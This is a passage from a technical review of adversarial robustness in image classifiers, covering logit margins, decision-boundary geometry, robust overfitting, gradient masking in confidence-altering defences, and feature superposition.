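Logit margins can rank images well within a network, but they don't necessarily rank networks. Ngnawé and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD adversarial training, 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 had a logit margin below 11.04. In another ResNet-18, trained with a method that uses synthetic images, the corresponding threshold was 2.83. A logit margin of 5 would therefore be a warning sign in the first network but reassuring in the second. The first network has the higher threshold but is less robust, with 36.9% robust accuracy against 55.5% for the second.

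The group's shortcut for estimating robust accuracy therefore starts by attacking 500 random images to find the right logit margin threshold for a given network. The next step is to count how many of the 10,000 test images are correctly classified and have a margin above that threshold. The estimates were accurate for the margin-consistent networks but not for the two exceptions.

Within an adversarially trained network studied by Seguin and colleagues, images with larger logit gaps are more robust, but between networks the relationship reverses: the network with standard training has larger logit gaps and is less robust. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It causes no confusion if everyone is clear about whether they are comparing images or networks, but a statement such as "confident predictions are more robust" could refer to either.

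Standard and adversarially trained networks differ in which images they are confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images within each class by the network's confidence. The rank of 11.8% of images differed by more than half the length of the ranking between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while the standard ones were confident about a more varied set. A large logit gap therefore reflects how the network was trained as well as how easy the image is.

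It is less clear whether logit margins rank images by robustness within standard networks. Seguin and colleagues found that a large logit margin offered no protection in these networks, but they tested at a budget that fooled the networks on every image, which left no differences to detect. A test that measures the smallest successful perturbation avoids this problem. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, study how to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. They report a correlation of 0.68 on CIFAR-10 between the logit margin and the smallest perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which like FAB tries to keep the perturbation small. If their network had standard training, as is usual in calibration research, logit margins carry some information about even tiny input margins. However, for normally distributed data,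 a linear correlation of 0.68 corresponds to a τ of only about 0.48, well below the usual values in adversarially trained networks.

### The distance and shape of the boundary

Measuring the decision boundary in pixel space makes the logits unnecessary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) did this for two CIFAR-10 architectures, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training. The measurements used 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten per class.

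For each image, they searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the decision, then the shortest at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. If adversarial examples were rare pockets near an image, the second or third perturbation should have been much longer than the first. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given distance for the two ResNet-50s, calculated from the group's reported accuracies.

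| ℓ2 distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The median distance to the nearest boundary is slightly more than 0.1 for the standard network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. These measurements show an increase after adversarial training, although Paiton and colleagues write in their abstract of distances that "reduce". In both networks the boundary is only moderately farther away in the tenth direction than in the first, and it usually stays close between these directions too. When the group tried 100 random mixtures of the directions per image, the distance grew smoothly as they mixed in more directions.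 They had to leave out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the permitted pixel range, in some cases more than half of the mixtures for the standard network.

These results count against the old idea that adversarial examples are isolated points and the idea that they come from thin spikes in the boundary. They also suggest that a defence that blocks only the worst direction would achieve little, because in the standard network 89 of the 100 images would still have a boundary within 0.25 in the tenth direction.

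The group also measured how sharply the boundary bends. At any point, a surface in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. They replaced the networks' ReLUs with a smooth activation because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases, where curvature is undefined. Adversarial training made the boundary much flatter, with the largest difference in the directions the attack had found and a smaller one in random directions. This fits the view that adversarial training reduces curvature between the image and the boundary as well as the slope, though the boundary's own curvature is not quite the same quantity.

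### Training method against architecture

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects boundary distance and curvature much more than the architecture does. This holds for the four networks they tested. The two standard networks had very similar boundary distances, and both kinds of adversarial training increased the distance far more than the choice between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 changed it.

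But both architectures are residual convolutional networks, and one is just deeper and wider than the other. The comparison is between one of the largest known changes in training and a fairly modest change in architecture, so we can't infer from it how a transformer, or a network without residual connections, would have behaved.

The comparison is also less useful for explaining why some robust networks are better than others. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had the larger boundary distances. Paiton and colleagues attribute this more to training settings than to architecture, but the networks came from different research groups and differ in both, so the data can't separate their effects. The sample is also small, with one trained network of each type and curvature measured on 50 images for the ResNet-50s and ten for the WideResNets. Paiton and colleagues did train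 MNIST networks from five random starts and found little variation, which makes a chance result less likely.

Their measurement of the variety of wrong classes near an image depended more on the network. Adversarial training increased this variety for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50s but for only six in the WideResNets. A theory that considers only the runner-up class, such as that of Cubuk and colleagues, may therefore suit some networks better than others.

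### Logit gaps during training

Cubuk and colleagues claimed that the statistics of logit differences do not change significantly during training. Seguin and colleagues tracked these statistics for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and found large changes that depended on the kind of training.

Standard training soon raised the largest logit on nearly all the training images. The distributions of the largest logit and of the logit gap both became almost symmetric around a high average. Adversarial training raised the largest logit on only some images, and for most of the training run the logit gaps stayed small, with a long tail of confident predictions. Late in training, the adversarially trained networks also became confident on most training images, but their gaps on test images stayed small.

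The claim is therefore wrong about the distribution as a whole, but a narrower version may still hold. The linear law for adversarial error requires only a positive density of logit margins at zero, and a distribution can shift far towards larger margins while keeping some density there. The exponent would then stay near 1 throughout training even as the density at zero changed. But that density helps set the prefactor, so an explanation of why networks differ must include the changes dismissed in the claim.

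Accuracy also depends on when in training a network is tested. Seguin and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks at epoch 40, which gave the best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Networks with the same architecture, data and training method can differ in robustness if they are saved at different epochs of one training run. This happens because of robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack worsens on test images while the loss under attack keeps improving on training images. The decline in accuracy often begins soon after a cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

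Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, offer an explanation based on the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150. In each epoch, they estimated the 20 largest curvatures and the gradient noise in the corresponding directions.

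A large learning rate keeps the network out of sharply curved regions, because big steps overshoot in a narrow valley and throw the weights out of it. For an optimizer with learning rate η and momentum κ, training is stable only where every curvature λ satisfies

λ < 2(1 + κ) ÷ η

With κ = 0.9, the sharpness limit is 38 at the first learning rate, 380 at the second and 3,800 at the third, so each cut in the learning rate lets the network enter regions ten times as sharp.

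Xu and Zhang connect this to robustness through an upper bound on the loss under attack on new data. One term of the bound adds up λσ² over directions in weight space, where σ² is how much the weights fluctuate in a given direction. Once the fluctuations have settled, each direction contributes

λσ² = ηγ ÷ [(1 − κ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + κ))]

where γ is the variance of the gradient noise. Just after the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, λ and γ have hardly changed, so this term drops by a factor of about ten or more. Robust accuracy on test images jumps at the same time. Over the next 50 epochs, the largest curvatures grow about fourfold and the noise about twofold. The term rises again, and robust accuracy declines.

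The formula matches the timing of the changes well, but their sizes less well. If the learning rate is cut to a tenth and the noise doubles, the term is at most about a fifth of its value before the cut. It can account for the start of the decline, but not by itself for robust accuracy falling all the way back to its earlier level. The bound has other terms, and the group's evidence for the mechanism is mainly that these quantities rise and fall together.

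Adversarial weight perturbation discourages sharp regions of the loss by perturbing the weights during training. In a network trained this way, curvature and noise grew much less, and the network generalized better under attack. This supports the account linking curvature and noise to poor generalization under attack, but the method also left the training loss high, so it changed more than the curvature.

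Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary in pixel space, which adversarial training flattens. Xu and Zhang instead measure how the loss curves as the weights change, and adversarial training makes this curvature much sharper than standard training does. They argue that the two effects go together, because keeping the loss low under attack requires a few sharply curved directions in weight space. Whether a "flat" network is robust or fragile therefore depends on which space the word refers to.

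### Early robustness to noise and blur

Robust overfitting is a problem of adversarial training, but something similar may happen in standard training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that early in training, a network's first layers become robust to natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast, but later lose much of that robustness. They did not test adversarial perturbations.

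Researchers compared the features that a ResNet-18 computes for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the first layers, the two sets of features were most similar early in training and then drifted apart, while in the deeper layers their similarity did not steadily decline. The researchers then froze the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in its training on ImageNet, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. Returning the first layers to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%.

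Yang and colleagues froze the first layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and later freezing gave slightly less robust networks. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves these layers at their random starting weights, so there was no learned robustness to preserve. This makes the claim in the paper's title that robustness "emerges" less certain. The benefit may come from preventing the first layers from learning fragile features.

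It is unclear whether the finding carries over to adversarial perturbations. Ford and colleagues showed that fewer errors in random noise go with a larger distance to the nearest error, so freezing early layers might enlarge the input margin a little. But that relation concerns Gaussian noise, not blur or contrast. Yang and colleagues also found that freezing made the loss less sensitive to input changes, but they tested random directions, not adversarial ones. A direct test would estimate input margins at each epoch of standard training.

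### What correlation cannot settle

Adversarial training shrinks the logit gaps, moves the decision boundary away from the inputs, flattens the boundary and sharpens the loss in weight space, in the same training run. In a set of networks that mixes standard and adversarial training, each of these quantities will correlate with robustness, even if only one of them affects it. Adding more networks of the same two kinds would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't show which quantities affect robustness. According to Xu and Zhang, a 2023 comparison by Kim and colleagues found that no single measure reliably indicates how well a network's robustness will generalize.

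The correlations within a network have a different weakness, in that they may not be causal. A clear picture of a horse may have both a large logit margin and a large input margin because the picture is clear. If so, raising its logit margin by other means would not make it more robust. The logit margin would still be useful for finding vulnerable images, since detection only requires a correlation.

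Seguin and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training new networks to copy the logits of an adversarially trained one, using only clean images. Copying the logits exactly gave a network with 75.2% clean and 30.4% robust accuracy. They then kept the same ten logit values for each training image but assigned them to classes in the order a standard network had ranked them, which preserved the robust network's small gaps between logits. Networks trained on these targets reached 87.9% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. Matching the robust network's confidence was therefore not enough to make a network robust, and it also had to learn which wrong classes the robust network scored highly for each image.

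## Experiments that change a network's confidence

If small logit margins or high output entropy make networks fragile, training that enlarges the margins or lowers the entropy should make them more robust. One group tried this and reported a gain. Others trained networks to be less confident and also reported gains. Most of the gains from both approaches disappeared under stronger attacks.

### Penalizing output entropy

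Cubuk and colleagues reasoned that if many inputs have nearly tied logits, pushing the logits apart should help. They added the output entropy, multiplied by a strength λ, to the training loss:

new loss = old loss − λ × Σ p log p

The experiments used λ = 4.5 on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10. The penalty favours confident predictions, whereas several earlier methods penalized confidence to improve accuracy on new data.

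On MNIST, the logit margins shifted to larger values as intended, and fewer images had small margins, although the distribution near zero kept its power-law shape. Accuracy under white-box attack rose on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed at 94% for the CIFAR-10 network and fell by 0.8 percentage points for one of the MNIST networks.

The penalty made no significant difference against black-box attacks, however, so the group turned to architecture. The usual black-box test is a transferred attack, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another without using the target's gradients. If the penalty had moved the decision boundary away from the images, transferred perturbations should have failed more often too. A gain that appears only when the attacker uses the network's own gradients suggests that those gradients have become less useful to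 the attacker, an effect called gradient masking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because transferred attacks are weaker and might not reveal a small real gain.

A network can also reduce the penalty just by scaling up its logits, which doesn't change the classes it predicts. For example, if the logits are 5, 3 and 0, the first class is correct and λ = 4.5, doubling the logits reduces the loss from 1.93 to 0.43.

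### How a large margin hides the gradient

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of a correctly classified image with logit margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to the margin has size

1 − p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^m)

where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at 100. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so above a margin of about 104 the computed slope is exactly zero. Part of the gradient disappears much earlier, because p itself rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17.

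PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients do little to weaken it. But if an entry is exactly zero, it has no sign, and the attack does not move that pixel.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, had this problem. It trains a first network with all logits divided by a temperature T, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and uses the second network with T = 1. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reports that the method cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰.

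Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the distilled network learns larger logits to make up for division by the temperature T during training. On MNIST with T = 100, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. They divided the logits by 100 before the softmax and made two smaller changes to the attack, which then made the network assign 96.4% of digits to a chosen wrong class. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits with an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network harder to fool. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also traces the failure of older attacks on distilled networks to gradients that round to zero.

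A more general remedy is to rescale the logits separately for each image. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the logits by the current margin and multiplies them by a constant t, so that the margin in the loss is always t. With two classes, the gradient is then proportional to t ÷ (1 + e^t), which is largest when t is about 1.28. The resulting attack was stronger on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than attacks using plain cross-entropy or the scale-free loss of Croce and Hein.

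Rounding may not explain the gain from the entropy penalty, which Cubuk and colleagues demonstrated mainly with the one-step least-likely-class attack. That attack raises the probability of a class whose probability is near zero, and its gradient stays large however confident the network is. If masking produced the gain, it must have taken another form, such as gradients that change direction within a short distance. A multi-step attack with many random starts would help to show whether it did.

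### Softmax temperature in training

Training at a high temperature without the distillation step has the same effect on the logits. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and then tested and attacked them at temperature 1. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack |
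|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

A network that loses less than one point of accuracy under PGD, without adversarial training, would be far more robust than any on the public leaderboard. Vanishing gradients are a more likely explanation for such a small loss. If training brings the margin, after division by the temperature, to 10, then at test time, without that division, the margin is 100 for the network trained at temperature 10 and 300 for the one trained at 30. The first is close to the point where gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the second is far beyond it. PGD accuracy jumps between these two temperatures.

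Attacking at temperature 1 weakens the gradients of a network trained at temperature 100, because it removes the division that kept the probabilities away from 1. Xuan and colleagues argue instead that it keeps the gradients at full strength. They also found that PGD hardly changed the logits of such networks and took this as a sign of robustness, but an attack whose gradient is zero would leave the logits unchanged too.

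The Carlini–Wagner attack normally compares logits directly, so it should avoid the problem, and it reduced accuracy from 95.05% to 37.32%. But it left the ordinary network at 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced that network to 0%, so this version of the attack was weak. The gain of about 18 points over the ordinary network is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

They report no results for FAB or for AutoAttack's scale-free loss, neither of which depends on the size of the logits. They concede that their networks do not withstand targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, and they classify both of these attacks as targeted because each selects a rival class to aim for. That does not justify leaving them out, because any perturbation within the budget that causes a misclassification counts against robust accuracy.

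### Making networks less confident

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logit gaps than ordinary ones. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training shrinks the gradients even more than the logit gaps, which raises the ratio of margin to gradient. They asked whether shrinking the logits directly would also shrink the gradients.

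They tried two methods. Label smoothing replaces the label's 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with less extreme values:

new label = old label − α × (old label − 1/N)

where N is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.95, the correct class gets 0.145 and each of the others 0.095. The loss is then smallest when the correct logit leads the others by only ln(0.145 ÷ 0.095) ≈ 0.42. Logit squeezing adds a penalty, β times the overall size of the logits, to the loss.

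Neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing worked alone. On MNIST, a network trained with label smoothing had 0% accuracy under PGD, because its margins collapsed along with its gradients. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised its accuracy to 76.81%, compared with 11.75% for noise alone and 93.20% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise appeared to beat adversarial training, with 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD compared with 45.84%, and with higher clean accuracy.

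The lead did not last when the attack took more steps. The accuracy of a similar squeezed network fell from 52.30% to 40.94% under 1,000 steps of PGD, and the group acknowledged that the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one against such strong attacks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already found a much larger drop in squeezed networks they trained themselves, also with noise. On MNIST, the squeezed network's accuracy was 70.6% under the usual 40 steps of PGD, 39.0% under 200 larger steps, and 5.0% when the attack started from 10,000 random points per image. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 pixel levels, the squeezed network's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7%.

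Plots of the loss around test images showed many local maxima, where PGD gets stuck, which is why the attack needed so many starts. Shafahi and colleagues had made similar plots for eight images and saw nothing unusual, but a plot along two random directions can easily miss local maxima. They did not run an attack with thousands of starts, so it remains uncertain how much of their networks' robustness was real.

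### Label smoothing without noise

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with smoothed labels but without added noise or adversarial examples. With the smoothing parameter α set to 0.9, its logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing. They tested it alongside a network trained adversarially using Mądry and colleagues' method, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

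| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| The same, with a loss based on the logit margin | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 starting points with varied logits | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD perturbations transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

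The transferred perturbations are the clearest sign of masking, since they fooled the smoothed network far more often than perturbations computed from its own gradients. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign. Changing to a margin loss made almost no difference, so the gradient had not vanished as it does in very confident networks. It pointed in directions that did not help the attack, and better starting points solved the problem.

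Shafahi and colleagues found that smoothing alone gave no robustness, even under ordinary PGD, but they tested this on MNIST with a different architecture, and both the dataset and the architecture can affect masking.

Very high or very low confidence can therefore make an attack less effective. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares 19 networks. For four of them, PGD with cross-entropy loss overestimates robustness by more than 7 percentage points. One of the four had very large logits, and another had logits close to zero.

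### Pairing clean and perturbed logits

Adversarial logit pairing penalizes differences between a network's logits for an image and for a perturbed version of it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in 2018 and claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network released with the method. The original evaluation used 20 steps of PGD. Increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, and with up to 1,000 steps accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack made the network predict the attacker's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

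Logit pairing also affects confidence. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that pairing acts partly as a penalty on the size of the logits. Halving every logit cuts the squared difference between the clean and perturbed logits to a quarter, even if the network is no more stable.

Unlike squeezing, logit pairing trains on perturbed images, and some of its benefit may be real. Mosbach and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network with pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for one trained on an even mix of clean and perturbed images. On MNIST, pairing raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9% when added to mixed training, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% when added to training on perturbed images only. They used 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

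### Smoothed labels in adversarial training

Smoothing combined with weak adversarial training can still produce false robustness. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, starting from a large random perturbation. Without smoothing, the network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Increasing only the smoothing raised its accuracy to about 75%. The masking was much weaker when they trained against a ten-step attack instead.

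They identified the same problem in feature scattering, a published defence that also uses strong smoothing. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.6%, but Croce and Hein measured 36.64% using AutoAttack.

According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), suitably smoothed labels, such as the probabilities from a teacher network, nevertheless improve robustness and reduce robust overfitting in proper adversarial training, though researchers have no unified explanation. Lower confidence may not be the reason, because a teacher's probabilities also indicate which wrong classes resemble the image. Experiments by Seguin and colleagues suggest that this information matters.

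Xuan and colleagues also combined temperature with adversarial training, applying it only to the loss on clean images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at temperature 1 to 49.16% at temperature 70. Without results from a stronger attack, we cannot tell how much of this gain is real.

### Training for a larger input margin

Other methods try to increase the distance between images and the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues (2020) search for the shortest perturbation that fools the network on each training image and train the network on the perturbed image, so the perturbation size varies by image. Atzmon and colleagues (2019) find points on the decision boundary and train the network to move the boundary away from the images. Both methods work in pixel space, whereas Mustafa and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020) separate the classes in the network's feature space.

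Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks from all four groups, with a budget of 0.031 for the Atzmon network and 8/255 for the rest:

| Network | Reported accuracy under attack | Cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, pixel distance | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.44% |
| Atzmon, pixel distance | 43.17% | 79.67% | 40.22% |
| Mustafa, feature distance | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
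| Pang, feature distance | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Pang, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.48% |
| Mądry, adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

The two pixel-space methods kept most of their reported robustness but did not beat plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The Ding network looks more robust than the Mądry network under the cross-entropy attack alone, but less robust under the full set of attacks. Both methods kept a small lead on MNIST, with 91.40% and 90.85% against 88.50% for plain adversarial training.

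Separating the features barely improved robustness by itself. Pang's network had 93.52% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy, and the version that resisted attacks was adversarially trained. Large distances in feature space don't help if a small change in the pixels can still move the features just as far through the earlier layers.

One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested was trained to enlarge its input margins, so margin methods are still worth studying. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the margin method from that of the rest of the training recipe. Elsayed and colleagues trained networks to enlarge the margin divided by its gradient. They published in 2018, before AutoAttack existed, so their original results are not comparable with those in the table.

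### Margins relative to the steepest slope nearby

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that confidence itself protects a network. Networks with very large logits and networks with very small ones both had high accuracy under weak attacks, but strong attacks removed most of it. The experiments are weaker evidence against the more careful version of the theory of Cubuk and colleagues, in which adversarial error depends on the density of near ties multiplied by the slope of the margin. The entropy penalty lowered the density, but the slope wasn't measured, so we can't tell whether the product fell.

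Shafahi and colleagues measured both the margins and the gradients. Label smoothing alone shrank them together, and robustness fell slightly, as expected from the ratio of margin to gradient. Adding noise shrank the gradients much more than the margins, so the ratio rose. But robustness improved much more against one-step attacks than against multi-step ones. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network that appeared to beat adversarial training was 24 points less accurate under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, compared with a 10-point difference for the adversarially trained network.

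The gradient at an image can be small even when the function becomes steep a short distance away, and training with noise and smoothing seems to produce networks like this. The confidence account therefore holds only in a form close to Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, which divides the logit margin by the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around the image. A network with large margins by that measure is robust, whatever its output entropy. But this nearly restates the definition of a large input margin, and it doesn't explain why some networks have smaller gradients than others.

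## Experiments on interference between features

A network's logits can be very sensitive to its input if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of whiskers, that the layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. In such a layer, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to store features this way, and suggested that attackers could exploit the interference.

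Networks can tolerate such overlaps when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

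### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores one feature for each of three classes, along the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

An input consists of three amounts of evidence, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The layer multiplies each direction by its evidence and adds up the results. The network then computes each logit by projecting this sum back onto the direction for that class:

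logit 1 = x₁ + 0.71x₃

logit 2 = x₂ − 0.71x₃

logit 3 = x₃ + 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂

If the evidence is 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the logits are 0.4, 0.5 and −0.07, and the network correctly picks class 2. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.1, the logits become 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03. The network now picks class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence and the attacker changed only the evidence for class 3.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation for networks of this kind. The network maps an input x to a smaller layer, h = Wₑx, and computes the logit of class c as w_c·h. To make class k overtake class j with an ℓ2 perturbation of a given size, the attacker should choose

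δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two logits by the inner product of δ and the vector on the right. For a given length of δ, this change is largest when the two vectors point the same way. In the example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the evidence in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. A perturbation of length 0.05 makes the logits tie, although class 2 still leads by 0.05 in evidence. With three dimensions and no overlaps, the proportions would be 1, −1 and 0, and the logits would tie only when the evidence for the two classes was equal.

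The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with v₁ and v₂, and an attack between those two classes would not change x₃. But the network would have a different weakness, because raising x₂ would help class 3 overtake class 1.

### Adding up many small overlaps

Overlaps of 0.71 are extreme. Suppose instead that a feature overlaps by only 0.1 with each of 300 others. When one of those is active at strength 1, it changes the first feature's readout by 0.1, which a ReLU with a small negative bias can filter out. But an attacker can change all 301 features slightly, each in the harmful direction. If the ℓ2 size of the change is ε, the readout moves by

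ε × √(1 + 300 × 0.1²) = 2ε

which is twice as far as without the overlaps. If the attacker could instead change every feature by ε, the readout would move by 31ε. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about pixels, but the overlaps between features can differ between networks that take the same number of pixels.

If features of unit length spread evenly over a layer, the sum under the square root equals the number of features per dimension, so the squared error that an attack causes should grow in proportion to that number. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern in networks that reconstruct features rather than classify inputs. Vulnerability, which here means additional reconstruction error, more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

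### Removing superposition in toy classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to pick the class with the most total evidence. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another. None of 1,000 attempted attacks on it succeeded at any perturbation budget tested, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one.

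In another experiment, one class was forced to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension. These are the robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2:

| Middle layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
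| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Along each row, adding classes increases crowding but also makes near ties in the evidence more common. The column for one class per dimension suggests that this second effect matters, since neither network there has superposition, but the one with five classes is less robust than the one with two. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes is therefore fairer. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. Crowding therefore seems to reduce robustness a great deal in these networks.

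The group also reports that PGD perturbations closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between two logits, with or without superposition. The result for Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is more informative. Its perturbations had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network, compared with about zero for random directions.

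### Changing robustness to see whether superposition follows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports tests of the relationship between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Its toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Sparser inputs also change the data used for the attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active.

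Networks trained on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than networks with standard training at the same sparsity. In one pair examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network.

Two results suggest that vulnerability depends on how a network's features are arranged as well as on how many it stores per dimension. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, possibly because activating one feature then pushes its partner's readout below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Robust networks were also often more robust than predicted from their number of features per dimension.

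In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could change only robustness. They took ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different strengths and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. It should do worse when more features overlap. Gorton and Lewis found that the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also simplify activations in ways unrelated to overlap, for example by confining them to fewer directions.

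In the last stage of a ResNet-18, PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. FGSM raised it only to 128.

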